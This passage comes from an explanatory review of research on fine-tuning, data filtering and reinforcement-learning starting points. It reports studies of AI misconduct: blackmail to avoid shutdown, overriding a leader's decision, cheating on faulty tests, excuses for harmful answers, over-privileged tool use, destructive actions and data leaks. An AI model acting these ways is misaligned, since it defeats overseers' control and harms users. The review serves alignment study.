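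Ren and colleagues repeated the training with the same problems and final solutions but without the long reasoning, and safety fell much less. After training with reasoning, the models often began with a warning, added a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. A rule-based detector found such justifications in 67% of these models' replies, compared with 31% after training without reasoning and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist until they found a way round an obstacle, and that they treated refusal as another obstacle. If this is right, an unwanted habit carried over from the training problems to harmful requests.

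Good behaviour learned through reinforcement learning can also fail to carry over to new situations. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model that answered as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After SFT on equal numbers of examples from each character, the model used each about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B from 40% to zero, although the two sets contained the same questions.

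The reward favoured Alice, so the model also adopted Alice's refusals. The researchers designed the model to fail in this way, so the result doesn't measure how common such failures are. It shows that a rising score on the training tasks can hide a collapse in performance in other situations.

### Generalisation and variety in 2023

An older experiment is closer to ordinary dialogue. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF at summarising and following instructions, using 7-billion-parameter models. The summarising models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles as well. The new material for instruction following included a broad public collection and a harder set of requests with several dependent steps. GPT-4 judged the results.

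RLHF did better than SFT on both familiar and new inputs. As in the Sparrow experiment, however, the RLHF models started from the SFT models and so had received more training. A fairer measure of generalisation is how far each model's score drops when the inputs change. The drops were about the same on news articles and the easier instructions, so in those tests RLHF produced a better model overall but did not improve generalisation. On the requests with several steps, the RLHF models' scores dropped clearly less.

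RLHF also made the output less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and those from the RLHF model were much more alike in wording and meaning. A stronger KL penalty did not restore the variety, and it lowered quality. The lack of variety matters to someone who asks an assistant for ten different story ideas, and to a developer who samples many replies to keep the best, since choosing among nearly identical replies gains little.

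### The experiments behind "Teaching Claude Why"

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether good conduct carries over to new situations. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models working as autonomous agents faced fictional ethical dilemmas, and they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model tools and a job to do.

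Their main measure was the average rate of misconduct in three kinds of *honeypot*, a scenario designed to elicit bad behaviour. The model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average rate was 22%.

The first attempt at a fix resembled SFT on highly rated dialogue. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning on these reduced misconduct only to 15%, even though the scenarios were similar in structure to the tests. Choosing transcripts by their scores from the preference model used in RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising proper behaviour in such settings.

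They next added a passage to the prompt Claude used when writing the replies. It described an agent that opposes deception, is open about its doubts, and will argue against an unjust rule but leave the final decision to people. They removed the passage before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. The judge again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted. With the best of several such passages, misconduct fell to about 3%.

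The replies in both datasets avoided the bad behaviour that the prompts invited, but those written with the added passage more often discussed why. In one such reply, an agent has the chance to alter performance data. It objects that the comparison is unfair, notes that changing the data would falsify records, and decides to raise the matter through proper channels. A filter that checks only the action would accept this reply, and would also accept one that leaves the data alone without mentioning the chance to alter it.

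| Training data for SFT | Tokens | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written with the added passage | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

When the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, the variants they retested gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 3%.

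The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where the "difficult advice" dialogues matched a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the test. In these dialogues, the user faces a dilemma, such as whether to break a norm or avoid oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant only gives advice. It has no tools, no job to protect and no chance to misbehave in the way the honeypots test.

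Claude produced them in stages. It drafted a user's question from one section of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and then improved the question. It answered with an added passage in the prompt, as before. Finally, it reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer. Skipping the step that improved the question raised misconduct only to 2%, which is within the margin of error, but skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%.

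That last figure complicates the explanation. The unrewritten answers had also come from a prompt that encouraged good values, yet they barely helped. The rewriting may have added better reasons, but it could also have corrected bad advice or made the answers more thorough. The two honeypot datasets give cleaner evidence for the value of reasons, because the assistant resists the temptation in both. (All of these datasets had Claude's private reasoning switched off, so the reasons appeared in the reply itself.)

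Training on the difficult advice also gave the best result on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Training on near copies of a test can make the test score a misleading guide to behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

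Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents instead of dialogues. Texts about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and they report that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. They also made the safety conversations used in reinforcement learning more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complex system prompts. Results on the honeypots then improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

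A model that behaves well in one set of tests can still misbehave in a new situation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated an AI laboratory that was about to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent running the experiment had already objected, and the project's leader had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.5, which no longer misbehaved in the original tests, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5.

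The Claude models always told the team what they had done, so in this scenario honesty carried over better than respect for a human decision. The researchers searched for failures and refined the scenario partly using Opus 4.5, so these rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use.

### The same dialogues, different lessons

The reasons behind an action matter even when the action is the same, partly because a set of good replies usually fits several principles and the SFT loss doesn't determine which one the model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with chats about cheese. A chat in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese.

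The researchers took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B that had only been pretrained, and trained one on synthetic documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both copies then went through SFT on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first tended to prefer cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. A rater who read only the chats could not have predicted which of these preferences a model trained on them would show.

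A *model spec* is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Li and colleagues call their extra stage model spec midtraining because it comes between pretraining and SFT. They also tried it on a safety problem, using documents that explained how to think about being replaced, including why fear of replacement can distort judgement. SFT then used conversations with one question and one answer. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to do harm to prevent that.

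| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

For Qwen3, training on examples with written reasoning alone produced most of the improvement. With up to 80,000 of these examples, SFT almost eliminated the misconduct and matched the combined method. The documents therefore seem most useful when good dialogues are scarce. With them, Li and colleagues reached comparable results using 10 to 60 times fewer examples, depending on the model and on whether the examples included reasoning.

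The researchers also compared different ways of writing the spec. They started with five rules and either explained the values behind each rule or added more detailed rules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both changes reduced misconduct. Explanations worked better against one failure, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with the extra rules.

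### Stock refusals and explained refusals

Good behaviour also has to survive later training, because companies often fine-tune a finished assistant for their own purposes. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of a model's refusals affects how well they survive this training. Many models refuse with a stock phrase. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

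Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. For the harmful requests, some versions learned stock refusals, others learned an existing assistant's normal replies, and a third group learned replies that analyse how and why each request is harmful. The researchers then trained every version on 10,000 more harmless examples, with no safety data. The table shows how often each version gave harmful replies to a standard set of harmful requests.

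| Model | Safety replies | After safety training | After further training | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | stock | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| | ordinary | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 |
| | explained | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | stock | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| | ordinary | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 |
| | explained | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | stock | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
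| | ordinary | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 |
| | explained | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

The models trained on explained replies were the safest at both stages in all three cases, but their safety was not clearly more durable. Llama was the only case where they lost the least safety. On Qwen, the explained replies led to a larger loss than the stock refusals did, but the model still ended up safer because it had started so much safer. Even the best model ended up giving harmful answers to well over half of the harmful requests, so better wording can't replace safety data in the later training.

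Training on a stock refusal seems to teach the model little about the request. Within about 100 training steps, the models learned to repeat a fixed refusal nearly perfectly, and they learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. Zhang and colleagues also measured the size of the update that each kind of reply would cause in the model's output layer. It was 58.6 for a stock refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary sentence and 7.3 for a reply written for the specific request. A reply that needs only a small update is closer to what the model would already write. However, the replies also differ in length, and the measurements don't separate the effect of length from other effects.

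Training against bad replies did not keep one Mistral model safe through later training on harmless data. After direct preference optimization, the model gave harmful replies less than 1% of the time. After the later training, the rate rose to 75% when the optimization had used ordinary preference pairs, and to 71% when it had used pairs chosen to favour safe, informative replies.

### What a good dialogue has to contain

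Suppose a developer wants an assistant never to pretend that it has a body. If the developer trains it on a thousand dialogues in which users ask about lunch and the assistant says that it's a computer program and doesn't eat, it might learn little more than that reply. A better set would vary both the question and the instructions around it. One user might ask, for example, whether the soup at a certain café is any good.

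The reply about the soup should also explain the reason for the rule, perhaps by saying that the assistant has never tasted the soup and that an invented opinion might mislead someone choosing where to eat. It could offer to summarise other people's reviews instead. The same reason applies to hotels, mattresses and running shoes, which the stock sentence doesn't mention. In some dialogues, a user could ask for advice about honesty that doesn't involve the assistant's own body, similar to Anthropic's difficult advice examples.

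To select such replies, a developer would have to change what raters look for. Sparrow's probing filter could accept an answer that followed the rule only by luck. Raters could also judge whether the reply recognises the problem and gives a sound reason that fits the case.

Improving the ratings doesn't help when the model rarely writes the desired replies. Anthropic worked around this by changing the prompt during sampling and by having a model rewrite the answers. Both methods rely less on people rating replies and more on people writing the principles that shape them.

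Asking for reasons could also teach a model to make excuses, such as "for educational purposes", if raters reward any explanation that sounds thoughtful. In Anthropic's experiments, models filtered and rewrote the dialogues, so it is unclear how reliably human raters would tell a sound reason from a plausible excuse.

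## Why unwanted traits can survive filtering

Selecting good dialogue only works as intended if removing bad examples also removes the bad behaviour. It does in the ideal calculation earlier, where a rejected reply ends up with zero probability. But that calculation treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model applies what it learns from one prompt to others. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers removed the examples of a trait and the trained model still showed it.

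### Swapping replies and dropping prompts

Once Google DeepMind had found that SFT accounts for much of Gemini's safety behaviour, filtering the SFT data looked like the natural remedy for its faults. It worked poorly, and in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) the company's interpretability team tried to find out why. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- Negative emotion. A user keeps telling the model that it is wrong, and a judge model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
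- Doubt about the date. The model summarises documents dated 2026, and the judge counts how often it doubts that the year really is 2026. There are 800 such prompts.
- Blackmail. In a contrived test, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, and the judge counts how often it does so.

For comparison, the team used Olmo 3, an open model that showed none of these traits after its own SFT. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and built four training sets that differed only in the replies. One set kept Olmo's original replies, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. The replies in the other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, with one model per set. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

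Blackmail and doubt about the date both persisted when the training replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's data, Kimi or GLM. Since the prompts were the same, the replies must have caused most of the difference.

To narrow down the cause, the team mixed Gemini's replies with Olmo's. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two replies mentioned a date. The team varied what happened to those prompts and to the rest:

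| The 734 prompts with a date | The other 9,266 prompts | Doubt about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's replies | Olmo's replies | present |
| Olmo's replies | Gemini's replies | absent |
| dropped | Gemini's replies | present |
| dropped | Olmo's replies | absent |

Replacing about 7% of the replies removed the trait, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The results for blackmail were similar, using the 540 prompts where either model had played a role. Dropping these prompts is a stricter filter than most developers would use, because it also removes harmless mentions of dates and harmless role-play.

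The training loss suggests why deletion is so much weaker. Suppose that the model doubts the date with probability q on some prompt, and write q = σ(z), so that training changes z. If a replacement reply accepts the date, and everything else about the reply is ignored, its loss and gradient are

$$L = -\log(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = q.$$

Training on each such reply lowers z, most of all when the trait is strong. A deleted reply contributes no gradient, so z changes only through training on other prompts. If a model with the trait wrote the replies to those prompts, training on them may well raise z.

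Google DeepMind calls the results preliminary. The blackmail comparison also has a weakness, because Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail and may not have been capable enough to take it. However, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity only slightly less often after training on Olmo's replies, and when it did notice, it blackmailed less often than the other versions. A lack of ability therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement.

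It is also unclear how much more often Google's models doubt the date than other companies' models do. In a quick test, a commenter on Google DeepMind's post found that Gemma, the company's family of open models, did not doubt the date much more often than Alibaba's Qwen.

### Negative emotion

Negative emotion was an exception to this pattern. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual SFT prompts to Olmo's, and with Olmo's prompts the choice of teacher made little difference. Olmo's prompts may provide little information about how to respond to repeated rejection, or Gemini's usual data may contain frustrated replies to prompts that are missing from Olmo's data. The team did not distinguish between these explanations.

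Pretraining seems to matter too. When pretrained Gemini and Olmo models both learned from Olmo's data, Gemini still expressed more negative emotion. However, in *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, who designed the original version of this test, found that the pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo expressed similar amounts of distress. Later training increased it in Gemma but reduced it in the other two.

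Soligo and colleagues largely stopped Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model from giving highly frustrated replies by training it with calm examples. To collect these, they gave the model impossible number puzzles with reassuring text in the prompts, kept only the conversations in which it stayed calm throughout, and deleted the reassurance. They then paired the calm replies with frustrated ones and trained the model on 280 pairs with direct preference optimization. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of questions and to longer conversations. Because the training used frustrated replies as well as calm ones, the result doesn't show that SFT on the calm replies alone would have been enough.

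### What could carry a trait past the filter

Changing the teacher removed both doubt about the date and blackmail, so pretraining had not fixed these traits permanently, as one explanation Google DeepMind considered would require. The same prompts produced the two traits with one teacher but not with others, which is evidence against the idea that the prompts caused them, either by leaving the right behaviour undetermined or by pushing the model towards strange behaviour. Both explanations remain possible for negative emotion.

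Mild traces of the trait could also get past the filter. A reply might never question the year but still treat a recent event as implausible, and a model trained on many such replies could express open doubt. Google DeepMind could not rule this out, but the experiment suggests that any such traces were weak compared with direct examples, because 734 replies from another source cancelled the effect of more than 9,000 from Gemini.

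Another possible explanation is that the model infers from the data as a whole what kind of assistant would write such replies, then adopts that persona's other habits. The persona might be a character from the pretraining data, such as Gemini as people describe it on the web, or one that the model builds from the SFT data. Deleting the open expressions of doubt would still leave thousands of replies that fit the same persona.

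Google DeepMind found mild support for this view by mixing the two sets of replies at random. Doubt about the date rose smoothly with the share of Gemini replies, as one would expect if every reply added a little evidence. But blackmail increased when Gemini's replies to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, were added. The three traits behaved so differently that a single "Gemini" character, adopted as a whole, probably can't explain them all. The team's narrower explanation for blackmail is that Gemini readily plays roles, and a model that learns this habit will also play a blackmailer in an artificial scenario.

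### Subliminal learning

A trait can even pass through text that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. In their experiment, a prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any output that contains anything else. A second model, the student, trains on the numbers without seeing the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may choose cats more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended this experiment.

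Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start from the same model, so Google DeepMind counts its result as evidence against subliminal learning. Its students also did not simply copy their teachers, since they doubted the date less but blackmailed more.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. When the trait was a preference for wolves, the share of a Qwen model's replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but fell to 1.0% at rank 2. At rank 32, the share was 12.9% when they tested the student without the standard prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they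 trained all the parameters instead.

Related text may carry traits more reliably than lists of numbers. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts instead of choosing milder options. The teacher then wrote plans for 400 safe tasks, such as listing directories. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "clean", and trained a student on the rest. In tests such as handling an account that had broken the terms of service, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

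Results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. The keyword filter kept between 64 and 245 of the 400 plans, depending on the run, and Dang and colleagues found that this selection could itself leave a pattern in the whole set that cannot be seen in any single plan. Having a model check the plans one by one did not prevent the transfer either. The preference also passed from a Llama teacher to a Qwen student, so a shared starting model was not necessary.

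Human readers would probably do little better at spotting the cause. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. On 64 of them, machine learning researchers predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading model. People can therefore read every example in a dataset and still not foresee what a model will learn from it. These figures don't measure how common the problem is, because Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose effects were hard to predict.

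### Filtering Olmo's data

Rosser and Lee, working with Google DeepMind researchers, tested filtering on seven everyday assistant habits in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples from the model's SFT data. The habits included bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument, leaning towards liberal answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

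For each habit, the researchers ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it. One ranking came from a judge model that read every example, and others came from the model's internal activity or from estimates of each example's influence on training. The researchers removed the top 10% or 25%, trained again, and compared the result with removing the same number of examples at random. For every habit except refusal, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal.

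Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Training on programming problems alone still produced the liberal lean and the habit of giving both sides.

The ranking methods themselves were not useless. Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture led to harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to unrelated questions. They then removed half of the mixture in several ways:

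| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples among them | Misaligned replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | none | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Estimated influence on training | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Changes in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0% |

Filtering can therefore work when the behaviour comes from a distinct group of examples that a judge can recognise. Refusal appears to be such a case. It did not increase after training on programming alone, and it returned when Rosser and Lee added the examples most associated with it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a similar case in preference training. Some preferred replies in a dataset complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and a model trained on them helped a supposed novelist describe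 how to make a handgun fully automatic. After Goodfire removed the faulty comparisons, the trained model refused the request.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other habits were already in the model before SFT. Olmo 3's midtraining data include instructions and written reasoning. In a comment on the post, Kyle O'Brien, who is building a safety research laboratory, agreed that much of this material resembles the later SFT data. SFT may then only make the model act as an assistant more consistently, which brings out the habits already associated with that role. When Rosser and Lee started from a model without midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, especially against the phrase about feelings.

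This explanation also weakens the evidence. The midtrained model gave a usable assistant's answer in only 14.5% of tests, compared with 49% after the researchers' short SFT and 98% for the published Olmo model. Some of the habits may therefore have seemed to appear during SFT only because the midtrained model rarely gave usable answers. If so, the SFT data contained little for a filter to remove.

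Another commenter questioned the bold-text test, in which Rosser and Lee had stripped the bold markers from training examples and found no reduction in the model's use of bold. The commenter ran a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing the markers did reduce bold when it wasn't limited to the programming data. The commenter also found bold text in 69% of the earlier model's answers, compared with 29% in the original test, but warned that these results might contain errors. The experiments were small and all used LoRA, so they are stronger evidence that filtering can fail than that it usually fails.

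Filtering can also remove individual tokens within a reply. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested this after artificially adding traits to 5% of the prompts in Olmo's post-training data. Token filtering was less reliable against broad, diffuse traits than the paper's other methods, such as changing the reward.

### Exploitation learned from honest answers

A reply can reach the right answer and still show a habit the developer doesn't want. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) showed this with programming problems that came with tests, one of which was wrong. In one problem, a function had to find the smallest of three numbers, but the faulty test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. To pass that test, the model had to cheat by writing special code for that input.

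The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant cheating, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions. They sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only the honest ones. A judge model checked the solutions for cheating, and the researchers checked many by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 that remained, without the instruction to cheat.

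The resulting model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Leaving the instruction in place during training instead reduced cheating, even though every solution in the training data was honest in both cases.

The likely cause is the written reasoning before each solution. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In the example with three numbers, it considered adding code to bypass the faulty test and then wrote the correct function. SFT raises the probability of every token in such a reply, including the tokens where the model considers cheating. Because the instruction has been removed, the model learns to consider cheating without being prompted to.

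Subliminal learning can't be the only cause, because the same data also affected other models. GPT-4o cheated more after training on it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less than before, but still more than after training with the original instruction in place. Training on the solutions without the reasoning would have been a more direct test, and the researchers agreed with commenters that the study lacked it. They also doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models exploit their rewards today.

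The experiment matters for rated dialogue because raters usually judge only the final reply. If a model reasons about how to flatter a user and then gives honest advice, a rater who sees only the advice will approve it. The thoughts about flattery will then enter the training data if the developer includes the reasoning.

The same effect can be useful. Azarbal, who ran the experiments, later worked on a method that generates replies under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those replies under prompts that are more tolerant of it. The passage about good values that Anthropic removed and the reassurance in the Gemma experiment also rely on a prompt's influence remaining in the replies after the prompt is removed.

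### Repairing the data or the teacher

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, compared deleting harmful steps from training data with replacing the data. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent using software tools. Some records included harmful steps, such as slowing down another program without permission. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on these records, on copies with the harmful steps removed, and on new records written without harmful steps. Dixit then measured how often the trained model leaked confidential information in a fictional company.

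| Training data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| New harmless records from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| New harmless records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Deleting the harmful steps removed almost none of the increase in leaking. Replacing the records with newly written ones removed a little under half of the increase when the same teacher wrote them, and about two thirds when Claude did. Even harmless records increased leaking, so replacing them doesn't fully solve the problem. Dixit ran 1,000 trials for each model but used a single test prompt, and a different prompt might give different rates.

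Sparrow's two selection rules differ in the same way. When raters choose the best of four replies, the prompt stays in the data with a better answer. When the probing filter rejects a dialogue, it removes the situation from the data, and the model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. A developer could instead keep the difficult question and get a new reply by sampling again, asking a person to correct the old one, or using a different teacher. If 700 of 10,000 dialogues touch on the problem, only those 700 need new replies.

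Evidence from pretraining also suggests that unwanted traits can survive filtering. O'Brien reports that removing almost all discussion of AI from the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter model improved its alignment only modestly, while adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI helped far more.

To replace replies, the developer must know which prompts matter and have a source of replies without the trait. Both can be hard to find. Google DeepMind found the 734 date prompts by guessing, and several other guesses had no special effect on the date trait. A different teacher also has its own habits and may be a poor match for the student, as the Granite results described earlier show.

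Reinforcement learning on the teacher is the better remedy when the trait is spread across so much of the data that nobody can find the right prompts, or when every available teacher has it. The developer trains the teacher until the trait is gone and then has it write all the replies again. This takes more work than repairing a few hundred examples, but a company that trains a new student from the same teacher every few months has to do it only once. Google DeepMind claims only that a wanted behaviour is easier to pass on to later models once a teacher has it, for example through reinforcement learning, and did not test a teacher retrained to remove a trait. The reward would also have to detect the trait reliably. If it checked only final answers, the teacher could go on considering bad actions in its reasoning and pass that habit on.

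## Supervised fine-tuning as the starting point for reinforcement learning

A developer can also use an SFT model as the *starting checkpoint* for reinforcement learning, which is the saved model from which reinforcement learning begins. Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow this way and write that the SFT model gave them "a better initial starting point for RL" than Chinchilla did.

The paper makes this claim in one sentence and reports no measurement to support it. Its main experiments don't test the claim, because the models that started from Chinchilla lacked the search and reranking that Sparrow had. A direct test would be to run the same reinforcement learning from both checkpoints and compare the results. Other researchers have since run tests of this kind, mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

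### Sampling and anchoring

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model samples, and the starting checkpoint determines which replies it samples first. Suppose a user tries to make an agent describe its lunch, and the pretrained model replies that it is a program in only one of a thousand attempts. If reinforcement learning samples eight replies to this prompt, the chance that at least one includes this explanation is 0.8%. If SFT has already raised the explanation's probability to 5% per reply, the chance is 34%.

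The SFT model often also serves as the reference model for the KL penalty, as in InstructGPT, though perhaps not in Sparrow. The formula for the ideal RLHF policy contains the reference model but not the starting checkpoint. The reference model would therefore still matter if training went on forever, while the starting checkpoint matters only because real training is short and learns from a limited number of samples.

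In the earlier savings example, the source gave forbidden financial advice 30% of the time, and SFT on the better of two replies cut this to 9%. With β = 1, the ideal RLHF policy gives forbidden advice 18% of the time with the source as the reference model and 5% with the SFT model. With β = 0.2, the rates are 0.8% and 0.15%. A good reference model therefore lowers the rate by more percentage points when the penalty is strong.

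*sDPO* (2024) describes a test that varied only the reference model. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models with direct preference optimization, using three reference models: the SFT model itself (the usual choice), a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through preference training. The third gave the best results, so earlier preference training mattered more than size or general ability. The test measured general performance, not how often the models broke rules.

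### Why the likelier behaviour wins

In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published a toy model of how the start affects reinforcement learning. The policy chooses among a few actions, and each action i has an adjustable number θ_i and a reward r_i. The probabilities and the average reward are

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad J = \sum_j \pi_j r_j,$$

and a little calculus gives the direction in which training moves each θ_i:

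$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

The factor in brackets is the action's *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The update is the action's probability times its advantage, so if two actions have the same reward, the more likely one gets the larger update.

Suppose an agent can respond to the question about lunch by explaining that it is a program, changing the subject, or claiming to have eaten a sandwich. The first two responses earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. If their starting probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the average reward is 0.5 and the updates are 0.15, 0.10 and −0.25. If training follows the exact gradient until the false claim has a probability of 0.01, the explanation has a probability of about 0.82 and the change of subject about 0.17. The explanation began 1.5 times as likely as the change of subject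 and is now almost five times as likely, although both earn the same reward.

This happens from any unequal start. If actions 1 and 2 both have the highest reward r, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1-\theta_2) = (\pi_1-\pi_2)(r-J).$$

The last bracket is positive as long as some worse action remains, so an early lead always grows. If the two start equal, chance determines which one gets ahead. Geodesic ran the toy model repeatedly from an equal start, sampling only a few actions at each step, and the runs ended with very different preferences. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced this variation.

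Ties of this kind are probably common, because a reward rarely covers everything a developer cares about. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examined one case, using 544 simulated tasks for AI agents. Any of six tools could complete each task, but three gave the agent more access than it needed. To look up a meeting, for instance, an agent could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also opens emails and files. Six of the eleven models tested used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. If a developer rewarded only task completion, using either kind of tool would earn the same reward, and the toy model predicts that reinforcement learning would strengthen whichever tendency the starting checkpoint had.

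GPT-5.2 also chose powerful tools more often after safer ones had failed. It chose a powerful tool at the outset in only 5 tasks, after one safer tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. The failures were temporary errors, such as a lost connection. A developer who checked only the first choice would think the model much more cautious than it was.

### A good start can delay cheating

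Geodesic also considered a case in which the unwanted behaviour earns more reward. A successful attempt earns 1 and a failed attempt earns 0. Honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, so their average reward is 0.8. One way of cheating always works, so its average reward is 1.

Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.30 for honest work, 0.05 for cheating and 0.65 for failure. The average reward is 0.29. The update for honest work is 0.30 × 0.51, or 0.153, and the update for cheating is 0.05 × 0.71, or about 0.036. Honest work grows faster at first because the model samples it more often. Once failures have nearly disappeared, the average reward is about 0.8, so honest work no longer has an advantage. Cheating still has an advantage of about 0.2 and gradually replaces honest work.

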